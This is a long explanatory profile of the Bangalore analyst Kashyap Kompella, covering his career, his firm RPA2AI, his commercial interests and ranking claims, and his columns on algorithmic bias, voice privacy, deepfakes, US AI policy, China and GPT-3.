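# Kashyap Kompella's commentary on responsible AI and AI governance

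## Kompella's career and the work of an industry analyst

Kashyap Kompella is a technology industry analyst in Bangalore who writes, teaches and advises companies on artificial intelligence. An industry analyst studies a technology market and sells research and advice to the buyers, vendors or investors in it. Kompella runs his own analyst firm, RPA2AI Research, whose name stands for "RPA to AI". RPA, or robotic process automation, is software that does repetitive, rule-based office tasks by operating other programs.

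Much of Kompella's public commentary concerns responsible AI and AI governance. Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that it is fair, safe and accountable and protects privacy. AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks that a company or state uses to control how AI is built and used. A bank that wants its lending model to treat applicants fairly is pursuing responsible AI. Its AI governance includes the committee that approves the model, the tests the model has to pass and the manager who answers for its errors.

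Companies also buy AI governance products and services, and Kompella both comments on this market and sells in it. The *AI Governance Vendor Report* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, sorts these products and services into four categories, including policy and compliance work, technical assessment of data and models, and independent auditing.

Kompella's views reach managers, lawyers and investors because he works where they go for advice and training. According to *Kashyap Kompella*, his author page on the technology news site TechTarget, he teaches AI to MBA students, lawyers and board directors, and has co-written a guide to AI for lawyers (2024) and a book on AI governance and regulation (2025). In November 2020 he taught two sessions to executives at the Indian Institute of Management in Bangalore, one on funding AI businesses and one on AI due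 diligence, in which an investor or buyer checks whether a product's AI is real, central and effective. Most of these people buy, approve or finance AI systems, and few build them.

### How industry analysts earn their living

In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Pollock and Williams trace industry analysis to a small group of mainly North American firms that arose in the 1970s. It has since become a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, with Gartner as the clear leader.

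Kompella's earlier work shows what analyst firms sell. Thinkers360's *Kashyap Kompella*, his profile on a website that ranks business commentators, lists him as lead analyst from 2012 to 2017 on a report about workplace collaboration software, which he wrote for the analyst firm Real Story Group. The report ran to between 400 and 500 pages, and the firm updated it several times a year. Other reports in the series explained how a technology works, reviewed the leading vendors and advised on choosing and installing a product. Analyst firms generally sell this material by subscription, along with private consultations, and give away the columns, talks and press quotations that the public sees.

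Industry analysts sell advice to the companies they write about, which journalists do not normally do. Academic researchers submit their methods and data to peer review, while analyst firms that rank products follow set methods and review their work internally, since a vendor will contest a poor ranking. Usually only clients see the full results.

People in the trade disagree about whether analyst firms earn more from technology users or vendors. Influencer Relations' *Analyst CEO asks why do vendors spend with firms that don't influence* gives the usual position that in most markets, and especially outside the United States, most analyst firms get most of their money from organisations that use technology. The analyst executive who prompted the article doubted this for North America, having heard repeatedly that very few firms there earn a significant share from users. The difference matters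 to anyone reading analysts in the press because, according to The Holmes Report's *Are Tech Analyst Firms Headed for Disruption*, a public relations trade article, firms that serve vendors tend to get the most media exposure, while those that serve buyers have the most influence on deals.

Many firms serve both, and Kompella's former employer, Real Story Group, has criticized the practice. *The Myth of Technology Analyst Independence* likens technology analysts to Jack Grubman, a Wall Street analyst who boasted of a "virtuous circle" in which he took feedback from both investors and company chiefs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that this arrangement harmed investors. Real Story Group objects that analyst firms advertise their inside knowledge of vendors' plans, which the firms themselves often devised for a consulting fee.

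Analyst firms reject the charge. Gartner states that its analysts form their views without influence and work under a code of conduct. 3Sixty Insights' *Debunking the Pay-for-Play Perception in Analyst Firms* calls it a misconception that vendors buy favourable coverage, but concedes that the belief is common among vendors. Both firms are defending their own business. Survey evidence is somewhat less favourable. King reported in *Breaking Down the Analyst Value Survey* that respondents gave analyst firms an average score of 3.3 out of 5 for independence from their commercial relationships, and rated smaller niche firms the most independent. RPA2AI is a smaller niche firm, but the result for the group does not show how independent RPA2AI itself is.

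Analysts also connect start-ups with buyers. In the University of Edinburgh Business School's *SSIA Report*, a 2022 study with 500 participants, 79% of analysts said they work with start-ups specifically to recommend new vendors to buyers, but only 27% of start-ups saw exposure to buyers as a key benefit.

### Education and early career

Kompella trained as an electrical engineer at BITS Pilani, an Indian technical university, and took an MBA in strategic marketing at the Indian School of Business in Hyderabad. In 2011 he earned a distance-learning master's degree in business laws and a postgraduate diploma in intellectual property from National Law School in Bangalore. His diploma dissertation was on valuing patents. He added a certificate in public policy from the Takshashila Institution in 2014 and the CFA charter, a professional qualification for investment analysts, in August 2017. His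 training is unusual for someone who writes about AI ethics and leans towards law and finance rather than computer science or philosophy.

Rosenfeld Media's *About Kashyap*, a biography from his years at Real Story Group, describes Kompella's early jobs. He worked in product development at i-flex, a banking software company that Oracle later absorbed. At Wipro, a large Indian IT services company, he founded the usability and design practice and was a senior manager for corporate portals and content management. He then became a senior advisor at Information Services Group, a listed US consultancy, where he headed the research practice in India and advised large organisations on outsourcing.

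In 2011 he co-founded a start-up, GreenVeda, which built three prototypes in 15 months, including an image-recognition app for hair salons. The venture failed, and Kompella writes on his Thinkers360 profile that the experience helps his firm "separate hype from reality". He joined Real Story Group at about this time and rose to research director, the title that Document Media's *Kashyap Kompella* gives him. He covered marketing, collaboration and mobile software there, and took up AI ethics later.

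### RPA2AI Research

Kompella founded RPA2AI in 2018, although his Thinkers360 profile gives two dates. His own entry for the firm dates it to January 2018, while a company field on the same page reads "2024". The later date cannot be right, because other sources already connect him with the firm in 2018. Pelz-Sharpe and Kompella, in *AIIM 2018*, a podcast about a workshop they ran at an information management association's conference that year, introduces Kompella as chief executive of RPA2AI. Document Media's list of his articles begins in August 2018, under a biography that names him as the firm's founder. Only Kompella's own entry gives the month.

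Analytics Insight's *Kashyap Kompella, CFA*, a promotional profile from February 2020, describes the business most fully. The firm specialised in examining AI products for investors, such as venture capital and private equity funds, and for companies planning an acquisition. It also worked for large organisations as an "on-demand Chief AI Officer", advising on strategy, ethics, technology choices and change management. It had begun to work with governments and industry bodies on AI policy. Most customers were outside India, and the firm found them through partners in the United States. The Thinkers360 profile lists 11 to 50 staff.

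The 2020 description mentions AI ethics but does not list governance or audits as services. TechTarget's more recent biography lists both, along with AI investments, enterprise AI and ethics, and gives the clients as global corporations, venture capital or private equity firms, and government agencies. destinationCRM's *Biographical Information*, which lists a June 2025 article by Kompella, describes him as an AI auditor certified by ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems.

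A second business, AI Profs, began in October 2020 as a spin-off from RPA2AI. Kompella first presented it as a light form of consulting. *Kashyap Kompella*, a page by the speaker agency SpeakIn, now describes its work as AI education for employees. The firm also publishes lists of software vendors.

### Outlets and committee work

Kompella has written columns for *Information Today* and *Speech Technology* in the United States and for *Business Line* in India. India Speakers Bureau's *Kashyap Kompella* also lists columns for TechTarget and, in the past, Forbes.com. Reporters also quote him on technology news, including stories about mortgage software and office suites.

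Kompella served on the committee on ethical AI for business at IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards. He gives July 2019 as the date he joined. The committee's first paper, *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, lists him among 21 members, most of them from large companies such as IBM, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and BP. It urges companies to recruit a core team for AI ethics, sort risks into categories, record key decisions and set up governance structures, and it presents ethics as the duty of everyone who works with AI.

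Kompella's own contribution to the paper is a quotation about awareness. He argued that people readily see the moral dilemma of a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit, but "put AI on a pedestal" when an algorithm makes routine business decisions. He wanted to teach everyone involved what causes algorithmic bias, meaning repeated errors in an AI system that produce unfair outcomes for some groups. The paper states that committee members represent only themselves, so the quotation is evidence of his views, while the recommendations are the committee's.

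He has held a more senior IEEE role on another subject. IEEE's *Strong Sustainability by Design* (2023) lists him and Navroop Sahdev as co-chairs of the economics and regulation committee of Planet Positive 2030, an environmental initiative. IEEE describes the document as neither a standard nor a policy statement. The committee's draft chapter covers topics such as growth, landfill and greenwashing, so the post does not count as work on AI regulation.

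### Commercial interests

Kompella sells advice on the subjects he writes about. When he tells companies to check their AI systems for bias or prepare for regulation, he is recommending the kind of work RPA2AI sells. Stricter AI rules, whatever their merits, would tend to enlarge the market for governance advice and audits. His due diligence work also gives him a financial interest in doubts about AI products, since investors pay for it when they suspect a product's AI is weaker than the sales material suggests.

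This position is common among industry analysts. *Kasia Jakimowicz*, the author page of a senior analyst at Forrester, one of the largest firms, includes a November 2026 post arguing that companies have not embedded AI governance deeply enough in their strategy. Forrester sells research on that problem. Vendors also use analysts' work in their marketing. RecordPoint's *Responsible AI fails without a governed data layer* advertises the company's inclusion in a Forrester market overview, above a notice that Forrester endorses no product in its research.

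From May 2018 Kompella was also a technology advisor to Gemba Capital, helping it with due diligence and judging the market potential of possible investments. His Thinkers360 profile also lists him as a venture partner there, while India Speakers Bureau calls him an "advisor". Sangwan's *Igniting Fintech and Consumer Tech* describes Gemba as an early-stage fund that typically invests in 8 to 10 Indian start-ups a year. A venture partner usually helps a fund find or assess companies and may share in its profits, but Kompella's terms are not public.

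His other advisory posts include Digital Alpha, a technology services firm in New York, and Deep Analysis, another analyst firm near Boston. He has thus advised companies that buy technology, a company that sells technology services and a fund that invests in start-ups. Real Story Group's criticism describes the incentive that this kind of overlap creates. Readers have to examine a particular column to judge whether that incentive shaped it.

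### Biographical claims and rankings

Most public information about Kompella's career comes from Kompella himself. The sources for his degrees, job titles, types of client and first book's best-seller status are his own profile and author or speaker biographies, which their subjects normally supply. The biographies at TechTarget, India Speakers Bureau and SpeakIn describe RPA2AI's clients and services in almost the same words, as does *Kashyap Kompella*, a page on the website of Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI. The Stanford page lists no post for him at the university. These four biographies probably share one origin, so their agreement adds little evidence. They do not conflict with the older Rosenfeld Media biography on his education or employers, and IEEE's own documents confirm both of his committee roles.

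The promotional pieces need more caution. Analytics Insight credits him with "an Ivy-League education", though none of his universities is in the Ivy League. It also calls RPA2AI his second venture, but his Thinkers360 profile lists two earlier ones, GreenVeda and a pricing consultancy he co-founded in 2017. The magazine named him one of the world's ten "most innovative" AI executives in 2020, but its profile gives no criteria for the choice.

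His biographies also cite top-ten places in Thinkers360's rankings, including one for AI. Thinkers360's *Elevate Your Influence* explains that members add articles, jobs, degrees and talks to a profile and tag each item with up to three topics. An algorithm turns the items into points, which count towards the leaderboards for those topics. Kompella's profile shows 1,453 points: 395 as an entrepreneur, 392 as an author, 255 for academic items, 212 as an influencer and 199 as a speaker.

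Such a score measures how much a member has done and how fully the member has recorded it. Kompella's 2011 master's degree in business laws, for instance, carries the tag "AI". The fixed categories can also inflate a record. Kompella filed his IEEE committee membership under "advisory board", but added a note that he was not a board member and that no closer category existed. Among the twelve areas of expertise on his profile, RPA has the highest score, 77.91, while AI has 43.59. AI ethics and AI governance are not among the twelve.

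Thinkers360 also awards certificates by points. A member becomes a "Certified Expert" in a topic with 100 points, a "Master Expert" with 300 and an "Elite Expert" with 600 (Thinkers360, 2026). There is no judging panel, which the company says protects against bias, but this also means that no specialist has to read the work. Basic members can earn these certificates, while plaques and help with promoting content require a paid plan. Thinkers360 also sells sponsored leaderboards to companies. A high ranking is reasonable evidence that Kompella publishes and speaks a great deal about AI, but weak evidence about the quality of his judgement on how to govern it.

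## Columns on AI ethics and regulation in US magazines

Kompella's signed columns show his judgement better than his rankings do. He wrote the "AI Ethicist" column for *Information Today*, a magazine for librarians and other information professionals, and the "Interact" column for *Speech Technology*, a trade magazine about voice software. He also wrote for *EContent*, which covered digital publishing, and for The Hill, a Washington political news outlet. Most of the columns are only a few hundred words long, so he states positions in them more often than he defends them.

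Kompella's columns are mainly about harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fraud with cloned voices. None of the 23 titles on his *Speech Technology* author page mentions superintelligence, a pause in AI development or existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control).

### The AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles for automated systems that affect people's rights and opportunities. Kompella, in *The AI Bill of Rights*, his column for January/February 2023, called it a small step in the right direction and summarised its five principles:

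- Safe and effective systems: developers should guard against harm throughout a system's life, avoid poor data and show through independent evaluation that the system works.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: they should test for unfair outcomes by race, gender, religion, disability and similar traits before anyone sells or uses the system.
- Data privacy: they should limit the data they collect, ask for consent to each use and let people withdraw it easily.
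- Notice and explanation: people should know that an automated system is in use and get a plain explanation of its decisions.
- Human alternatives: people should be able to opt out and deal with a human where that is reasonable, and humans should oversee high-risk uses in areas such as health and criminal justice.

Kompella approved of the principles but noted that they were not binding. He placed the blueprint in "a rather long list of lofty statements" about responsible AI. He expected it to take effect through government purchasing, with federal agencies following the principles themselves and then writing them into their buying rules. Vendors that wanted government contracts would have to comply, and would eventually offer similar safeguards to private customers. He conceded that this last step would take longer without a legal requirement.

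The early steps went roughly as he expected. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 built on the blueprint. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI that affects people's rights, notify people it disadvantages and let people opt out where practicable. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that April the budget office replaced its instructions with new ones that put more weight on rapid adoption. Agencies must still test high-impact AI and have humans oversee it. The purchasing route has therefore partly survived, but the new administration changed its terms within months, which it could not have done with a statute.

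Kompella wanted to supplement the blueprint with guidance for particular sectors or agencies, since a bank cannot work out from a general ban on discrimination which test to run on its lending model. He also wanted a supply of credible, qualified outside auditors, because he thought nobody could otherwise be sure that companies were following the principles. The blueprint already called for independent evaluation, so his point was about who would carry it out.

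Kompella did not say who would license these auditors, who would pay them or what would happen to a system that failed. These details matter because a vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over the result, much as vendors may influence the analyst firms they pay. His firm advises on AI audits, so he had a commercial interest in the proposal. The argument for outside checks does not depend on that interest, but the proposal should have explained how auditors would stay independent.

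### Algorithmic bias

Kompella wrote repeatedly about algorithmic bias between 2019 and 2021. His August 2019 *EContent* article, "Architecture of Ethical AI Applications", defined such bias by its repeated errors and noted that the results can be illegal as well as unfair, according to Thinkers360. A text on the website The Tilt uses the same definition and gives three examples of how bias can enter a system without its makers intending it: the data may reflect existing injustice, someone may use the model outside its intended scope, or the model's design may not suit the task.

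In "Fighting against AI bias", a March 2021 column for the Indian newspaper *BusinessLine*, Kompella began with a belief he wanted to correct, that software should decide more objectively than people because it analyses vast amounts of data, while people have prejudices and can weigh only so much information.

A hypothetical hiring case shows why this does not follow. If a company's software screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and selects 60 from the first and 40 from the second, applicants in the second group succeed only two-thirds as often (40 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.67). As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The second group would need 48 selections to reach four-fifths.

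The gap alone does not prove that the software made errors. If 60 applicants in each group could do the job, the software rejected at least 20 capable people in the second group and may have rejected no capable people in the first. If only 40 in the second group could do the job, it may have made no errors. Kompella's definition is based on errors, so it clearly covers the first case. The White House principle, as he summarised it, concerns inequitable outcomes and could cover both. A company has to decide whether it is testing for errors or for inequitable outcomes, and Kompella used both ideas without separating them.

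In Speech Technology's *Mitigating Bias in Speech Recognition Systems* (August 2020), Kompella reported that researchers from Stanford and Georgetown universities had tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems got words wrong about twice as often for African-American speakers as for white speakers. Up to 23% of the transcripts for African-American speakers were unusable, compared with less than 2% for white speakers. Kompella expected similar results for other ethnic groups, which the researchers had not tested.

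He explained that a model works worse for groups underrepresented in its training data, so he told developers to collect more accents, dialects and non-native pronunciations. This is a sensible remedy for speech recognition, but it would not be enough in the hiring case. A model could learn from equal numbers of past applicants in both groups and still copy managers' unfair ratings of one group. More records of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern. The Tilt text allows for this problem by including injustice in the data as a cause of bias, while the 2020 column attributes bias to underrepresentation.

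Kompella also recommended diverse development teams, arguing that people do not notice their own blind spots. He cited no evidence that such teams build systems with smaller gaps between groups. Diverse teams may well think of tests that others would miss, but a company can measure the gaps directly whoever is on the team. According to Thinkers360's summary of a January 2021 podcast, he also said that humans should stay constantly involved in AI systems and that governance helps prevent bias and project failure.

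### Datasheets, model cards and trolley problems

In 2020 Kompella wrote three introductory columns on AI ethics for *Information Today*. In March he asked why AI ethics was necessary. In May he presented datasheets and model cards as practical tools. Companies can find some problems earlier if they know what their data contain and what a model can do. In July he discussed trolley problems.

A datasheet accompanies a dataset and records who collected the data and why, what the data contain, how people labelled them and which uses they suit. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, borrowing it from electronics, where parts come with a sheet of operating limits. Datasheets are meant to stop a developer from training a model on data with unknown gaps. In the hiring case, a datasheet could warn that the label "good candidate" meant only that a manager had once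 liked the applicant.

A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed at about the same time, does the same job for a finished model. It describes what the model is for, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly, with separate results for different groups. This helps keep buyers from using a model for the wrong purpose or trusting an average that hides a weakness. For example, a speech system that is 97% accurate for nine-tenths of its users and 77% accurate for the rest has an average accuracy of 95%.

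In Speech Technology's *NLP and Data Statements*, Kompella extended the idea to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that handles human language. He pointed out that most research covers only about 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, with English far ahead. He backed the "Bender Rule", named after the linguist Emily Bender, which asks researchers always to state which language they worked on. Otherwise, work on English is treated as work on language in general, while work on other languages is seen as a special case. He feared a vicious circle in which languages without useful software lose speakers and eventually die out.

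He also wanted developers to adopt "data statements", which Bender and Batya Friedman had proposed. These record why and how someone chose the texts or recordings, who the speakers were, who labelled the material and in what situation people spoke. Such a statement would have shown a buyer of speech software whether its makers had recorded enough African-American speakers. But it helps only if the makers write it honestly and the buyer reads it and is willing to reject the product. Many AI ethics tools come with little proof that they work in practice.

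Good documents also do not explain why a model reached a particular decision. Kompella took up this problem after the release of ChatGPT, in a column on explainable AI for Speech Technology. He argued that fairness and accountability both depend on transparency, because nobody can settle a complaint of unfair treatment or assign blame if the system's workings are hidden. He acknowledged that complex neural networks often perform better than simpler methods but are harder to understand, and that some companies had chosen simpler methods because they could understand them more easily. He also asked who an explanation is for, since a developer fixing a fault needs different information from a customer the system has refused. He called explainability an important tool but not a "silver bullet".

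The July 2020 column concerned a more famous kind of ethical question. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill several people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Trolley Problem*, the case sets a utilitarian approach, which would minimise deaths, against a deontological one, which forbids intentionally harming someone. Designers of self-driving cars may face a version of this choice. Kompella's quotation in the IEEE committee's paper suggests he thought routine business decisions were the more neglected problem. The hiring case is one such decision, where software can treat people unfairly every day without anyone noticing.

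### Voice assistants and privacy

Kompella's advice to collect more varied speech data leads to a privacy problem, because someone has to record the speakers and often listen to them. He discussed this in *Smart Speakers Should Embrace Privacy by Design* (Speech Technology, December 2019), after news reports that Amazon and Apple employees and contractors had listened to customers' recordings. A California bill, AB-1395, would have barred companies from collecting or storing such recordings without users' explicit consent.

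He explained that companies wanted people to listen to recordings because speech software improves when humans mark what it got right and wrong, so ending human review completely would slow progress. He argued that companies should collect recordings only from people who opt in, and let them opt out at any time. Companies should also state clearly who has access to the data, where and for how long they store it, and whether they share it. He wanted them to build these practices into products from the start, and warned that mistakes over either privacy or regulation could delay or even halt voice technology.

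This position is more favourable to regulation than the industry's usual complaint that rules stifle innovation. Kompella credited the bill, which had not passed, with drawing attention to the issue and having some positive effect, as Amazon, Apple and Google had begun to let users delete their voice histories. But his remedies for privacy and bias conflict. If people the software already misunderstands are less willing to opt in, the next version will be trained on even less of their speech. A company could pay volunteers from those groups to record samples, but this would cost more than using customers' recordings.

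*Digital Assistants and Privacy* (Speech Technology, November 2020), a later column on the same subject, is not reliable evidence of Kompella's views. He put a question to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and combined the best parts of its answers. He told readers this and invited them to judge the result. The model's text calls the privacy implications of digital assistants "very concerning" and lists four elements of privacy. It also quotes the US Federal Trade Commission without giving a source, and models of that period often invented quotations.

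### Deepfakes and cloned voices

Kompella's views on fake audio changed as the technology improved. In Speech Technology's *Security Threats to Speech Apps in the Age of Deep Fakes* (September 2019), he treated it mainly as a security problem for devices. An attacker could record a user's command and replay it, or craft a sound that people and software would interpret differently. Google's assistant, for example, had mistaken "cocaine noodles" for "OK, Google" and switched on. Kompella thought machine learning could help devices reject any command that did not come from a living person, because human speech contains breathing sounds and other clues that a loudspeaker does not reproduce in the same way.

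By late 2023 he was writing about harm to people. In a Speech Technology column on generative AI, he described a fraudster who imitated a chief executive's voice to request a wire transfer, and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. He also asked, without answering, whether a film-maker should recreate a dead person's voice and whether software that removes a call-centre worker's foreign accent reduces bias or adds to it. He expected courts and new regulations to settle some of the legal questions, and in the meantime told vendors to build in safeguards and buyers to plan for misuse.

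In *Voice Cloning Using Artificial Intelligence Is a Pandora’s Box*, a 2024 column in Speech Technology, Kompella wrote that anyone could now clone a voice cheaply from a short sample, and that fake voices lack the visual flaws that can give away a fake picture. He was also worried about elections, since 64 countries were due to hold national votes that year. The Federal Trade Commission had run a contest for ways to detect cloned voices, and the Federal Communications Commission had declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. Kompella called for audio watermarks from AI developers, public awareness campaigns, and a regulatory framework with guidelines for enforcement.

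His 2019 defence would not have helped the victims in these later cases. A telephone always plays the caller's voice through a loudspeaker, so the person who answers cannot use that clue to tell a relative from a recording. Criminals can also avoid watermarks by using a tool that does not add them. Kompella accepted that no single measure would be enough, and the case for combining several is strong. He did not say what the new rules should require or who they should apply to.

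### China and the AI race

Kompella's broadest argument for regulation is that it makes a country's AI better. He and James Cooper, a law professor at California Western School of Law, made this argument in The Hill's *No, China is not winning the AI race* (February 2022). They were responding to people who thought the West had already lost, such as Nicolas Chaillan, the Pentagon's former chief software officer. Chaillan had called the outcome "already a done deal", according to The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021).

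Kompella and Cooper argued that, other things being equal, countries with strong privacy laws produce better AI, because developers there face more scrutiny, and that these systems then find buyers abroad. They cited US rules on fair lending and credit bureaus as an example. They were responding to many people's belief that China would win in AI because its government and companies could gather vast amounts of personal data. They also welcomed American disputes over facial recognition, which had led San Francisco to ban its use by local authorities, because such disputes expose a system's limits and help set rules for using it.

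They saw further weaknesses in China. Its government had just imposed severe restrictions on technology companies and might hold back factory automation for fear of unemployment and unrest. They did not think China's growing numbers of papers and patents guaranteed dominance. The United States had leading universities, the most venture capital and the most start-ups worth over $1 billion.

Their main conclusion has held up so far. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from American companies, and the best Chinese models, which developers can download and run themselves, are only months behind. City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025) put the American lead at six to nine months at most, based on conversations with experts. In testimony quoted in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute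 estimated it at about seven months, though the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* presents this as an estimate that used to hold.

The reasons Kompella and Cooper gave have held up less well. They did not discuss computing power, which Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, described at the same hearing as the most important input to winning. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, after their article appeared, so the American lead may be due more to those controls than to privacy law. China's restrictions on its technology companies did not prevent the rise of DeepSeek, a start-up whose models surprised American observers in early 2025. Kompella and Cooper also expected the United States to become a global leader in AI regulation once lawmakers had acted. The European Union adopted a comprehensive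 AI law in 2024, but Congress has still not passed an equivalent.

Their lending example was weak because it showed only that American lenders face scrutiny. They did not compare American lending models with Chinese ones to show that the scrutiny had produced better models.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay republished by QOSHE, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that the United States and China are following different paths to AI leadership rather than running a single race. Kompella and Cooper mostly accepted the idea of a race and called it America's to lose, but they also suggested that both countries could win by working together on problems such as climate change.

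## Articles, interviews and talks for Indian audiences

For Indian audiences, Kompella has mostly discussed how companies and workers can use AI, and less often how to govern it. He has written articles for *Mint*, a business daily, and *BusinessLine On Campus*, the student edition of the newspaper *BusinessLine*. Reporters have quoted him on start-ups and new AI models, and he has given talks to students, teachers and managers.

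Kompella's signed articles are the best evidence of his views because he chose the arguments himself. In a news story, the reporter chooses the question and usually uses only a sentence or two of the answer. On his Thinkers360 profile, he briefly describes the themes of his talks but gives little of their reasoning. The profile lists 48 media interviews and seven keynotes, and its newest entry is from March 2022.

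### Edge AI

In July 2018 *Mint* published Kompella's article "Edge AI: The new frontier of digital transformation". Edge AI runs a model on or near the device that collects the data, such as a camera or a factory sensor, so the data does not have to travel to a distant data centre. Kompella began with the commercial case. He described digital transformation as using data from smart devices profitably, to run operations more efficiently, serve customers better or create new products, and argued that AI and connected devices were advancing it together.

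India also has a more basic reason to want edge AI. Shaikh (2025), in *Meet the Startups Behind India's Offline AI Bet*, describes companies that run AI offline because power constraints and patchy networks make remote computing unreliable. In 2020 one of them, Qure.ai, was testing software that looks for signs of tuberculosis and lung cancer in chest X-rays. Each scan was about 100 megabytes and had to be uploaded before the software could analyse it. At 2 megabits per second, the upload would take almost seven minutes (800 megabits ÷ 2 = 400 seconds).

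A model on the clinic's own computer avoids that wait and can keep the patient's scan in the building, which helps with privacy. But the developer may then find it harder to notice the model's mistakes.

### Deep-tech start-ups

Communications Today's *Why India Needs Deep Tech Startups*, a reprint of an October 2019 *Mint* story, quotes Kompella on "deep tech". The term loosely describes companies built on new scientific or engineering research. He saw more such companies appearing in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, which already do a lot of research. His examples were Achira Labs, which works on diagnostic tests, and Richcore Life Sciences, which makes proteins and enzymes without animal ingredients. He was more doubtful about AI software, where companies used the label freely and "one must take those claims with a pinch of salt".

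Other details in the story support his caution. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, counted more than 1,200 deep-tech start-ups among roughly 7,500 technology start-ups. But it used a loose definition that included any start-up pursuing innovation in fields such as AI, blockchain and cybersecurity. Nitesh Kumar Jangir, whose company makes breathing devices for newborns, wanted a stricter definition that required the work to contribute to science itself.

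The research firm Inc42 DataLabs recorded only $9.58 million of investment in Indian deep tech in the first quarter of 2019. That comes to about $8,000 for each company on Nasscom's list, which would not pay for much research. The figure does not prove that the list was inflated, because the two organisations may have counted different companies and Indian investors were reluctant to fund long research projects.

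He thought genuine deep-tech companies faced two main obstacles. India had plenty of science and engineering graduates but too few PhDs, and the companies needed "patient capitalists", investors who would wait longer for a return and choose start-ups for their intellectual property. He also expected larger companies to buy many of these start-ups, partly to hire their staff. Reliance Industries had agreed to buy three technology start-ups that March. But Hemanth Satyanarayana, founder of a mixed-reality company, told *Mint* that big technology companies in India generally preferred to build technology themselves rather than buy it.

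The Indian government has since tried to address both obstacles. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about ₹10,400 crore ($1.25 billion) that pays for computing power, models, data, safety work and skills, including fellowships for PhD students. In July 2025 the government approved a fund of ₹1 lakh crore (about $12 billion) to provide cheap, long-term finance for private research.

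These measures fit Kompella's diagnosis, but several other people in the *Mint* story also complained about funding or talent, so the match does not show that he influenced policy. The argument about Indian start-ups has continued. Outlook Business' *What's Holding India Back from Building Deep-Tech Unicorns* reports that commerce minister Piyush Goyal asked whether start-ups wanted to do "dukaandari" (shopkeeping) or compete globally. Many people thought the question was unfair.

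### GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020. That September, *Mint* ran a story on how businesses might use it, with comments from Kompella and others. Enterslice, an Indian consulting firm, published an article that appears to be a rewrite of this story, so its paraphrase is only a rough guide to what he said. According to Enterslice, he called GPT-3 a grand achievement but said that the "wow factor" soon wore off. He warned that it could produce nonsensical or insensitive text and cause trouble for companies that deployed it, and that criminals could use it to write realistic phishing emails.

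His warning about phishing proved sound. Fraudsters can now use a language model to write fluent messages tailored to each victim, so people can no longer rely on clumsy wording to spot a scam. His remark about the wow factor was a poorer guide to the technology's importance, since later models became far more capable and more than a billion people now use AI.

Kompella was also experimenting with GPT-3. Between 1 October and 30 November 2020, he used text it generated in a TEDx talk, a humorous piece about why AI crossed the road, his first column for *BusinessLine On Campus* and the column on digital assistants.

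The *BusinessLine* column, "Future Tense", was meant to explain which aspects of AI a business manager should understand well. For the first instalment, on 27 October, Kompella asked GPT-3 what those aspects were, then left out the irrelevant parts of its response and strung together "the good bits". He used the same method again in the column on digital assistants.

The experiment showed that GPT-3 could write passages about management that a columnist considered good enough to print, but not that it could write the column unaided, because Kompella selected the passages. He was open about the editing, as many later users of such models have not been, but his introduction did not say how much he had thrown away. If he had kept five paragraphs out of twenty, for example, readers would have seen only the best ones, while a manager who used GPT-3 without knowing the subject would also have had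 to deal with the other fifteen.

In 2026 a language model can write a coherent article in one attempt, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Showing that AI can fill a column would teach readers little today. But models still make false statements, which are harder to spot now that the writing around them is so good. An editor therefore needs to know more about the subject than Kompella needed to when he only had to remove plainly irrelevant passages.

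### Advice for managers

In later instalments of "Future Tense", Kompella wrote the explanations himself. He advised non-technical readers not to let terminology put them off and to grasp the basic ideas intuitively first. In December 2020 he reminded them that AI was an old field. Researchers had coined the term in 1956, and two waves of enthusiasm had since ended in disappointment and lost funding.

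His most useful column for managers, from November 2020, presented a definition of machine learning by Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under Mitchell's definition, a program learns if its performance at a task, on a given measure, improves with experience. Kompella turned this into three questions for managers: what decisions the software has to make, what data to collect, and how to evaluate the results.

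Suppose a company wants software to shortlist job applicants for interviews, perhaps using data from past applications. The company could measure success by how often the software agrees with its recruiters, but then a system that copied the recruiters' prejudices would score well. It could instead measure how well the people it hired performed, but then the company would learn nothing about good applicants the software had rejected. The choice of measure therefore partly determines whether the company will notice unfair treatment, and a manager can question that choice without knowing how to program.

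Kompella wrote about recruitment in a December 2020 column on preparing human resources managers for AI. It begins with a reader who applies for a job, passes the first selection, takes a test, has an interview and receives a polite rejection. Software can now carry out or assist with each of these steps, so an applicant may not know whether a person or a program made the decision. The notice principle in the White House blueprint was meant to solve this problem.

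### AI and jobs

In an October 2021 column, Kompella expected AI to affect almost every kind of office work. He called it a "horizontal technology" that would spread through functions such as marketing, finance and customer support, and through industries from banking to defence. If he was right, students could not avoid AI by choosing a particular career.

Kompella did not expect the transition to AI to happen quickly. He told Analytics Insight in early 2020 that it would "play out over the next 5 to 10 years" (2025 to 2030). AI has spread fast enough since then to make the forecast look reasonable, but he did not say what would count as the end of the transition, so nobody can check it exactly. He also thought technology was improving faster than organisations' ability to use it, which would make the change slower inside companies than in research laboratories.

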